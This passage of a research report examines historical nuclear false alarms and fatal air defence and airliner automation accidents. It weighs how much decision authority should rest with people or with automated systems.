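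Horowitz gave Field three objections. The first is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov questioned a false warning in 1983, but a future officer might not, or there might be no officer to question it. The second is that no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers would have to train the system entirely on simulated attacks. AI has improved greatly since 2019, but there are still no real attacks to train on. The third is that the United States can tolerate some loss of warning time as long as enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate.

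Lowther and McGiffin answered the last point by saying that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, but a faster launch would not stop those warheads either. Strengthening the forces that would survive, which is one of their own options, would address their concern without the risk of a machine acting on a false warning.

### Near misuse and the public record

The documents show who had authority and on what conditions, but not how often someone came close to misusing it. The instructions were among the best-kept secrets of the Cold War. According to Burr, the first published references to them appeared only in the early 1980s, and the Defense Department took nearly two more decades to agree to release details. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, report that many command-and-control "misadventures"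 are still secret in at least some nuclear states, and most likely in all.

As with false warnings, the absence of any misuse is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if the risk had been 1% a year, there would have been about a three in four chance of no misuse in the roughly 30 years from Eisenhower's authorisation to the late 1980s. A count of near misses would be more informative, but a commander who decided to fire during a radio blackout and then changed his mind would have had good reason not to record it.

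## Incident records: false warnings of nuclear attack

Commanders who nearly misused their authority had good reason to keep quiet about it, but false warnings are harder to hide because they set off conference calls, engine starts and official inquiries. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented, with records that include declassified memos to President Carter. The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995 are known mostly from interviews and public statements.

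### How often weak alarms occurred

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the US warning system after the alarms of June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that NORAD's computers combined the satellite and radar reports and sent the result to Strategic Air Command (SAC), to the Pentagon's command centre and to a backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which looked for missiles launched from submarines, also reported directly to those three posts, so officers there could compare NORAD's version with the original data. The other sensors reported only to NORAD.

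Hart and Goldwater also counted NORAD's three levels of warning conference. Only the highest, the missile attack conference, would bring in the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Over those 18 months, officers held nearly seven routine conferences a day and discussed a possible threat about every four days. There was one threat assessment conference for every 37 possible threats. According to the National Security Archive (2024), no real alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference, although Carter took part in a rehearsal of one in October 1977.

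The routine conferences were called after heat sources that resembled a launch, or after changes to the sensors that might produce odd readings. Hart and Goldwater thought the system had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, which meant accepting many false indications. By Bayes' rule, a signal that appears twice a week without an attack is very weak evidence of one. NORAD spokesmen estimated that computer and communications faults also sent out false information two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no records of these incidents before June 1980.

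The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. On October 3, 1979, a West Coast radar misidentified a spent rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom of the White House staff, who joined the call, reported that one of three radars had indicated the launch "with high confidence" (Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive (2022), *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*). On March 15, 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands involved four real missile launches, and the projected impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

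Computer or communications faults caused the other two, in November 1979 and June 1980. Only these two fit the explanation in Marsh's thesis, which traced all of NORAD's serious alarms to the computers that combine the sensor feeds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists a fifth conference on June 6, 1980. That appears to be a mistake, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm stayed below the level of such a conference.

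### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. A National Security Archive summary puts the number of missiles at 1,400. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says the display had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It looked convincing because it was a simulation of such an attack.

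Software was simulating an attack to test NORAD's new computers, and the simulated data somehow reached the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

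Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) passed on a secret memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response to Carter. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack, even though the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within a minute. A Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, which rejected the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, possibly because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment. Officials saw no need to bring in the president, the only person who could order a launch.

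Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, citing the *New York Times*, says that missile bases went on "low level alert". Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had received orders to raise their alert. Brown's account is probably the most reliable because he was writing privately to the president within two weeks of the incident, although he wanted to defend the system.

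Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Each side could mistake the other's precautions for signs of an attack. When journalists later asked whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, a US defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a 46-cent chip in the device that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

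On May 28, false numbers appeared for six seconds, and nobody acted on them. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes, its display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly landed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, gives these timings.

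NORAD's display showed no attack because its data arrived by a different route, and NORAD could not see the data it was sending out. When SAC telephoned, NORAD's officers said they had no sign of a launch. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

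The Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, however, the conference led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, so it raised the level of alert instead. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position for takeoff but stayed on the ground, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Pentagon. The conference ended after 32 minutes, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

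This may also have been the night when Brzezinski nearly advised Carter to retaliate. According to the former CIA director Robert Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reproduces an essay by Kimball that dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball's updated version (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980. June fits better because that alarm came at about the right hour and lasted long enough for three calls, and SAC's figures of 200 and 2,020 add up to just over 2,200. Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which were part of the November incident, so he probably merged the two stories.

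NORAD added an automatic check to catch the error if it happened again. On June 6, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned, and the new check failed to stop it. SAC's crews started their engines again, and their alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, although he trusted the people who checked them. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It also gave its officers a display of outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for line tests.

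GAO attributed the November and June failures to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing warnings, and considered both preventable. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom recommended an outside inquiry and a command system that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

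### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had lined up with the satellites' orbits, and the system misidentified it as launches. Soviet engineers later added a cross-check with a satellite in a different orbit.

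Petrov judged both warnings false. He said afterwards that he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't yet fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars had found nothing after several minutes. The lack of radar detections was weak evidence at first, because the radars couldn't see over the horizon and would have missed real missiles early in their flight of about half an hour. In those first minutes, Petrov's main grounds for doubt were his expectation of a larger attack and his experience of the system. Neither came from the satellites' sensors, so he had outside knowledge that a person at the decision link can add.

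Petrov's job was to monitor the satellites and report an attack to his superiors. He had no authority to launch weapons and controlled only how the warning was classified. Accounts differ on whether he reported the alarm as false or did not report it at the time. The alert level of Soviet nuclear forces is not known to have changed.

Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war depends on what his superiors would have done if he had reported the attack as real. Bruce Blair called the false alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He thought the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, killing all 269 people aboard, and NATO was about to deploy missiles in West Germany. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, said that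 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, deeply distrusted American leaders and that a confirmed warning might have made Soviet leaders want to strike first.

Others, most prominently Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubt that satellite data alone would have led to a launch. Petrov's warning would have had to pass through several senior officers and the political leaders before any launch order, and before the supposed missiles landed, radars would have shown that none were coming. Five warheads could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so leaders would have lost little by waiting.

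The sceptics have the stronger argument about what should have happened, but Blair's point is about what frightened people might do with a few minutes to decide. Petrov prevented one step on the path to an accidental war, and nobody knows how likely the remaining steps were. For the same reason, Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that the probability of launch in a crisis is equally likely to take any value.

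### A research rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled a Trident missile launched from a submarine. The radar worked correctly, and the false warning occurred because Norway's advance notice of the launch didn't reach the crew.

Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system, which would let him confer with his commanders and authorise a launch. Officers tracked the rocket until they could see that it wasn't heading for Russia. This took several minutes according to published accounts, but Russia has not released a log of the event. According to some accounts, submarine crews received orders to prepare for retaliation, but this is also unconfirmed.

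The Russian alarm reached a higher level than any of the American ones, since it involved the only person who could order a launch. The evidence behind it was much weaker, however. The radar had detected one rocket during a period of fairly good relations with the United States, and activating the command system did not commit Yeltsin to anything. He also had a political reason to show that he was in control, and his own statement is the main evidence that he used the system. The Russian warning system seems to have worked roughly as its designers intended, but it escalated an alert about a harmless rocket to the president. The same radar track would have been more frightening in a crisis.

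### What automatic rules would have done

Suppose a machine had received the same data and could order retaliation without human approval. Three possible rules give different results. Under the first, the machine treats any attack shown on the warning display as real. Under the second, it acts only if the display shows at least 100 missiles, which is a version of Petrov's reasoning. Under the third and strictest, it acts only if satellites and radars detect an attack independently, and it reads both directly instead of relying on a processed display.

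| False warning | Any attack on the display | At least 100 missiles | Satellites and radars agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, test data | Launches | Launches | Holds |
| June 1980, faulty chip | Launches | Launches | Holds |
| September 1983, sunlight | Launches | Holds | Holds |
| January 1995, research rocket | Launches | Holds | Holds if satellite confirmation is compulsory |

Judging a warning by the size of the apparent attack gives the right answer in 1983 and 1995 but the wrong one in the two American cases. Petrov's reasoning worked because his false alarm happened to be small. An officer who relied on it in November 1979 would have concluded that the attack was real.

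Requiring two kinds of sensor would have prevented a launch in all four cases, which strongly supports using independent sensors. It also weakens the usual claim that these incidents show the value of human judgement. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers rejected the warning largely by comparing the display with the direct sensor reports, and a computer can make that comparison faster. In 1983, an automated system with this rule would have waited for radar confirmation.

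But the rule would also have needed satellite and radar data that arrived through separate channels. In June 1980, a single faulty chip put false numbers into NORAD's outgoing messages, and a machine that took both kinds of data from those messages would have suffered a common-cause failure. The problem in 1995 would have been different. Russian satellites mainly watched the American missile fields, so the lack of a satellite warning was weak evidence against a launch at sea. If designers had waived the satellite requirement for submarine missiles, the machine might have launched on the basis of one radar track.

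Radars also give false warnings. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles after picking up echoes from the rising moon, and in October 1979 a radar on the US West Coast gave a high-confidence warning after detecting a falling rocket body. The Soviet launches of March 1980 were real, so satellites and radars could both have detected them correctly. A rule that checked only whether missiles had been launched would have failed, because the system would also have had to judge correctly where they were going.

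A strict confirmation rule could prevent a response to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many ground sensors and command posts soon after being detected. If the rule required confirmation from a radar that had been destroyed, the system would never launch. A country whose submarines can retaliate later can tolerate that, but it defeats the purpose of an automatic launch-on-warning system.

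Hindsight also makes it easy to choose the best rule. In June 1980, SAC's rule was that duty officers alerted the bomber crews on any indication of attack. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, defended this to Carter on the grounds that bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Starting engines does little harm and is reversible, so a low threshold made sense. Even so, SAC then changed the rule to require officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor reports first. Using the same low threshold to launch missiles would have been catastrophic. The automatic check that NORAD wrote after June 3 failed three days later on the fault it was meant to catch.

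People were better at noticing unexpected problems. The officers at SAC rang NORAD, and officers at several posts realised that their numbers didn't match. A programmer could have included a test for mismatched numbers, but only by anticipating the problem. Hart and Goldwater doubted that checklists could cover every possible scenario. They also asked whether controllers confused by stray data could have responded properly to a real attack. The June alarms caused what they called "an air of confusion", which could have led controllers to miss one.

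### Alarms that left no record

These four cases are the ones that became public, and all ended safely. If one had led to a launch, the investigation would probably have looked very different, and there might have been no one left to carry it out. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. GAO also found in 1985 that false events had not stopped. The Soviet record is much thinner than the American one, so nobody knows whether the 1983 incident was exceptional.

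The American conferences give a rough idea of how reliable officers were, but only for weak alarms. None of the 147 conferences on possible threats led to a launch recommendation to the president. If officers had wrongly confirmed 2% of such alarms, they would have had about a 5% chance of getting through all 147 without an error. There were only four threat assessment conferences. Even if officers had a 50% chance of wrongly confirming a serious false alarm, they would have dismissed all four about 6% of the time.

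The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension with Moscow. He also thought defence officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed.

Repeated false alarms can also make people careless. After the November 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" about handling them. Brown worried that officers might come to ignore a real warning. That failure could not appear in the records because no real attack occurred. For a false alarm, an officer who dismissed it out of habit would have produced the same log entry as one who had checked every sensor.

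## Accident investigations: air defence and airliners

None of the nuclear false alarms on record led to a launch, but similar failures in air defence and civil aviation have killed people. Eight aircraft losses between 1988 and 2024 caused 1,043 deaths. In five, an air defence crew shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft. In the other three, an airliner's automatic flight systems received false readings.

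### Patriot batteries in the Iraq war

Patriot is an American air defence system whose radar and computer find and classify incoming targets. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of March 22–23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

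Almost every check that could have corrected the computer was unavailable. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio query, and friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

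The computer treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A missing reply is weaker evidence the more often friendly equipment fails. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. It also counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile. If only 1% of friendly aircraft failed to reply, there would be 40 friendly aircraft without a reply for each missile, and a missing reply alone would imply about a 2% chance of an enemy missile.

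The computer's other criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The British board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq actually had. It also found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because the battery was its apparent target. The crew formally made the decision, but they knew so little beyond what the screen showed that the computer's classification effectively determined it.

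*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only that crews prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which carries its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, killing the pilot.

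The standby order put the human decision at the wrong point in the chain, because the director thought he was deciding about readiness when he was actually deciding about a launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that unfair hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

Hawley blames the Army's reliance on Patriot's automatic mode. That mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space, far above any friendly aircraft. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where mistaken identity is much more likely. He had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army trusted the automatic mode more after the 1991 Gulf War and cut its crews' training and experience.

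The shoot-downs vindicated Hawley, so he isn't a neutral source. But the Defense Science Board agreed with him that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not a war with so few enemy missiles, and it recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in the last minute. He thinks an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

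After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis radar and combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly from take-off. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside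 a civilian air corridor, but the crew remembered a fighter descending towards them.

Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do it while fighting Iranian gunboats. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator picked up an IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He had left his equipment aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again, but the crew kept treating the track as an F-14. A petty officer then reported repeatedly, eventually shouting, that it was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his own console. The large screen the captain was using could not display altitude.

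The machine only supplied information, which is the lowest grade of delegation. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. Navy medical experts attributed the false reports to "scenario fulfillment". Once the crew felt sure they faced an F-14, the experts said, they unconsciously distorted new data to fit that belief.

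The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. The aircraft had left a partly military airfield during a gun battle, was flying straight towards the ship and had not answered warnings. But its silence was weak evidence of hostile intent. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the distress frequency, and that the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for.

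Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the combat system. An automatic system might still have fired, however. Standing instructions told ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a program following them would also have faced a silent aircraft approaching the ship. Crist ordered a correction to those instructions.

The captain also asked his superior for permission to engage, and the superior agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. The superior had no usable real-time data link and knew only what the Vincennes had told him, that an F-14 was approaching, so his approval was not an independent check.

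An earlier failure to stop an attack had made captains more willing to shoot. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors. Navy commanders then stressed to captains in the Gulf that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first, and Fogarty lists the Stark attack among the reasons for the decision to fire on the airliner.

Investigators found no negligence aboard the Vincennes and said that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly so close to a battle. They also suggested showing altitude on the large screen. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on such design flaws and traces both the Vincennes and Patriot cases partly to the way the US military buys and develops software. It notes that the Navy first blamed the crew for the 2017 collision of the destroyer John McCain, in which ten sailors died, but later investigations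 found problems with the ship's navigation software.

### Ukraine International 752

On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. Janes, the defence publisher, identifies the launcher as a Tor-M1 belonging to the Revolutionary Guards. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) says that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north. Every direction on its screen was wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the launcher, climbing away from the airport, but the operator saw a target approaching Tehran from roughly the south-west.

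The operator detected the target and, 25 seconds later, tried to report it to the Coordination Center, but the message did not get through. He fired a missile 20 seconds after that and a second one half a minute later.

Under Iran's rules, an operator who couldn't reach the center had no authority to fire, which is the opposite of predelegation. The launch was therefore unauthorised, even though the operator apparently believed he was stopping an attack. The center could have corrected him, since it had cleared this flight for departure about 20 minutes earlier. The armed forces had taken over such clearances that night to avoid shooting down an airliner by mistake.

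The rule failed because the launcher did not enforce it, so the operator could fire without the center's approval. A coded lock would have stopped him, but it would also have left the unit unable to fire if a real attack had cut its communications. The alignment error was easier to deal with, since checking the bearing of any object at a known position would have revealed it.

Iran investigated its own armed forces over the downing of Flight PS752, and other countries had limited access. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* records that Canada, which lost 55 citizens, could review what Iran released and monitor the investigation's progress. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by a Canadian forensic team, found Iran's account of the operator's errors incomplete. *Command and Control Failures* notes that, by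 Iran's own account, the military's coordination centre for civilian traffic had radar and flight data on the airliner. Iran hasn't explained where the launcher's immediate commanders fitted into that system, so blaming one operator may hide a failure higher up.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea while protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against the Houthis, a rebel group in Yemen. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the cruiser fired two missiles at two jets. One missile narrowly missed. The other hit, and the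 jet's two crew members ejected and survived.

The Gettysburg belonged to the same class as the Vincennes, but this time the investigators blamed the captain. The news site Task & Purpose reports that they called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. In a statement carried by Janes, the Navy also cited too little training with the rest of the carrier group, weak backup for the captain and poor cohesion. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger only after the launch, too late to use it.

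### The 737 MAX: acting on one bad sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

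Indonesian investigators found that a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor on the Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by 2.5 degrees each time it acted, up from 0.6 degrees in an earlier design. When the pilots corrected the movement with a switch, the program reset, waited five seconds and acted again on the same false reading. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before losing control.

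MCAS acted unless the pilots overrode it, but the Lion Air pilots didn't know it existed because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before with the same fault. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that MCAS used and landed safely. Their maintenance report didn't mention switching off the motor, and the next crew didn't learn of it. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at high speed. They appear to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed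 the nose down again.

Indonesian investigators blamed the reliance on a single sensor, the assumptions about pilots, the missing information, and errors by maintenance staff and the crew. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, but American and French investigators objected that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

Boeing's revised program compares the two sensors and does not act if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This is a form of deferral to the pilots when the data look unreliable. The program acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it.

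### Air France 447: handing the problem back

Deferral also has dangers, as the crash of Air France Flight 447 showed. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked all three of the aircraft's airspeed probes at about the same time. The computers could reject readings from a single faulty probe, but this was a common-cause failure that affected all three. When the airspeed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, and the controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

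The false readings lasted about a minute at most. The aircraft had been cruising steadily, and holding roughly the same pitch and engine power would have kept it safe. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The captain, who had been on a rest break, returned about a minute and a half into the emergency but never worked out what was happening.

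The stall warning made things worse. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. As the airspeed fell further, the computers rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

The BEA blamed the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall. It also noted that their training had not covered flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and that the cockpit displays gave them little help.

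The 737 MAX software did not compare the two sensors, which would have revealed the fault. The Airbus computers detected their fault and returned control to pilots who had seconds to grasp the situation. A safer handover would have given the pilots a simple default, such as holding the last pitch and power setting while they worked out which instruments to trust.

| Case | What was degraded | Grade of delegation | Time to decide | What investigators blamed |
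|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The crew's reports; the sensor data were right | Machine informs | 3 min 40 s, perhaps under 1 min in practice | Stress, lack of time, Iran |
| Tornado, 2003 | IFF, communications, missile criteria | Machine recommends | About 1 min | Criteria, rules, training, missing equipment |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Radar track of a missile that didn't exist | Machine acts unless vetoed | Only the interceptor's flight time | Tactical director; Hawley blames use of automatic mode |
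| Air France 447, 2009 | All three airspeed readings, briefly | Machine hands control back | About 4 min | Pilots' actions, training, cockpit displays |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | One angle sensor | Machine acts unless vetoed | About 4 s for each activation, in Boeing's assumption | Design, missing information, crew and maintenance errors |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Radar alignment, contact with command | Machine informs | 45 s | The unit's errors, according to Iran |
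| Super Hornet, 2024 | Identification of the jet, some equipment | Captain decides | Minutes | Captain, training, weak backup |

### Which failures more human authority would have prevented

More human authority would probably have helped in two of these cases. If Patriot had needed a separate approval to fire, the tactical director's order to get ready would not have launched a missile, although an operator looking at a convincing false track might still have approved. One Lion Air crew overrode MCAS and landed safely, and a design that let pilots override it permanently would probably have saved both aircraft.

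In three other cases, people already had the authority and used it wrongly, so giving them more could not have helped. The crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data, the Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 broke a rule that should have stopped him from firing, and the Gettysburg's captain fired at a friendly jet. A machine that refused to fire without contact with the center would have saved Flight 752. On Air France 447, giving people more authority was part of the problem, because the pilots received full control when they were least prepared for it.

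The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had the final say, so more formal authority would not have helped. They needed the wider air picture, the missing identification codes and training in spotting false alarms. Without these, they had little reason to doubt what the screen showed, so the case is only weak evidence of automation bias, which laboratory experiments can measure more cleanly.

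In most of these cases, the information that would have prevented the disaster existed but didn't reach the person or system making the decision. Battalion headquarters could have given the Tornado's attackers a better picture, the Vincennes's consoles showed the correct altitude, the Coordination Center near Tehran had cleared the airliner, and the 737 MAX had a second sensor that its automated system didn't use.

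### Correct decisions that nobody investigated

Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards. They rarely count how often the same design, rule or crew worked correctly, so they can't say how dangerous each one is. People made the final decision in four of the five shoot-downs, but that count depends on how often people and machines each get to decide, so it doesn't show that people are worse than machines.

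According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. With only two cases, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in 6,000 to one in 170,000. But Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in all, so 18% of engagements were against friendly aircraft. This share is much higher than the rate per sortie because real targets were rare, as with nuclear alarms.

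The other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. Whether the automatic mode was justified despite the two shoot-downs depends on how many missiles would have got through if crews had needed to approve each shot. The board's summary gives no estimate of this, and the full report is classified. If each missile would have killed ten people, letting even one through would have caused more deaths than the two shoot-downs did.

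Civil aviation has better records because airlines also report incidents that end safely. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and every crew had kept control. Handing control back to the crew usually worked, but it failed on Air France 447. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the unmodified 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came five months after the first.

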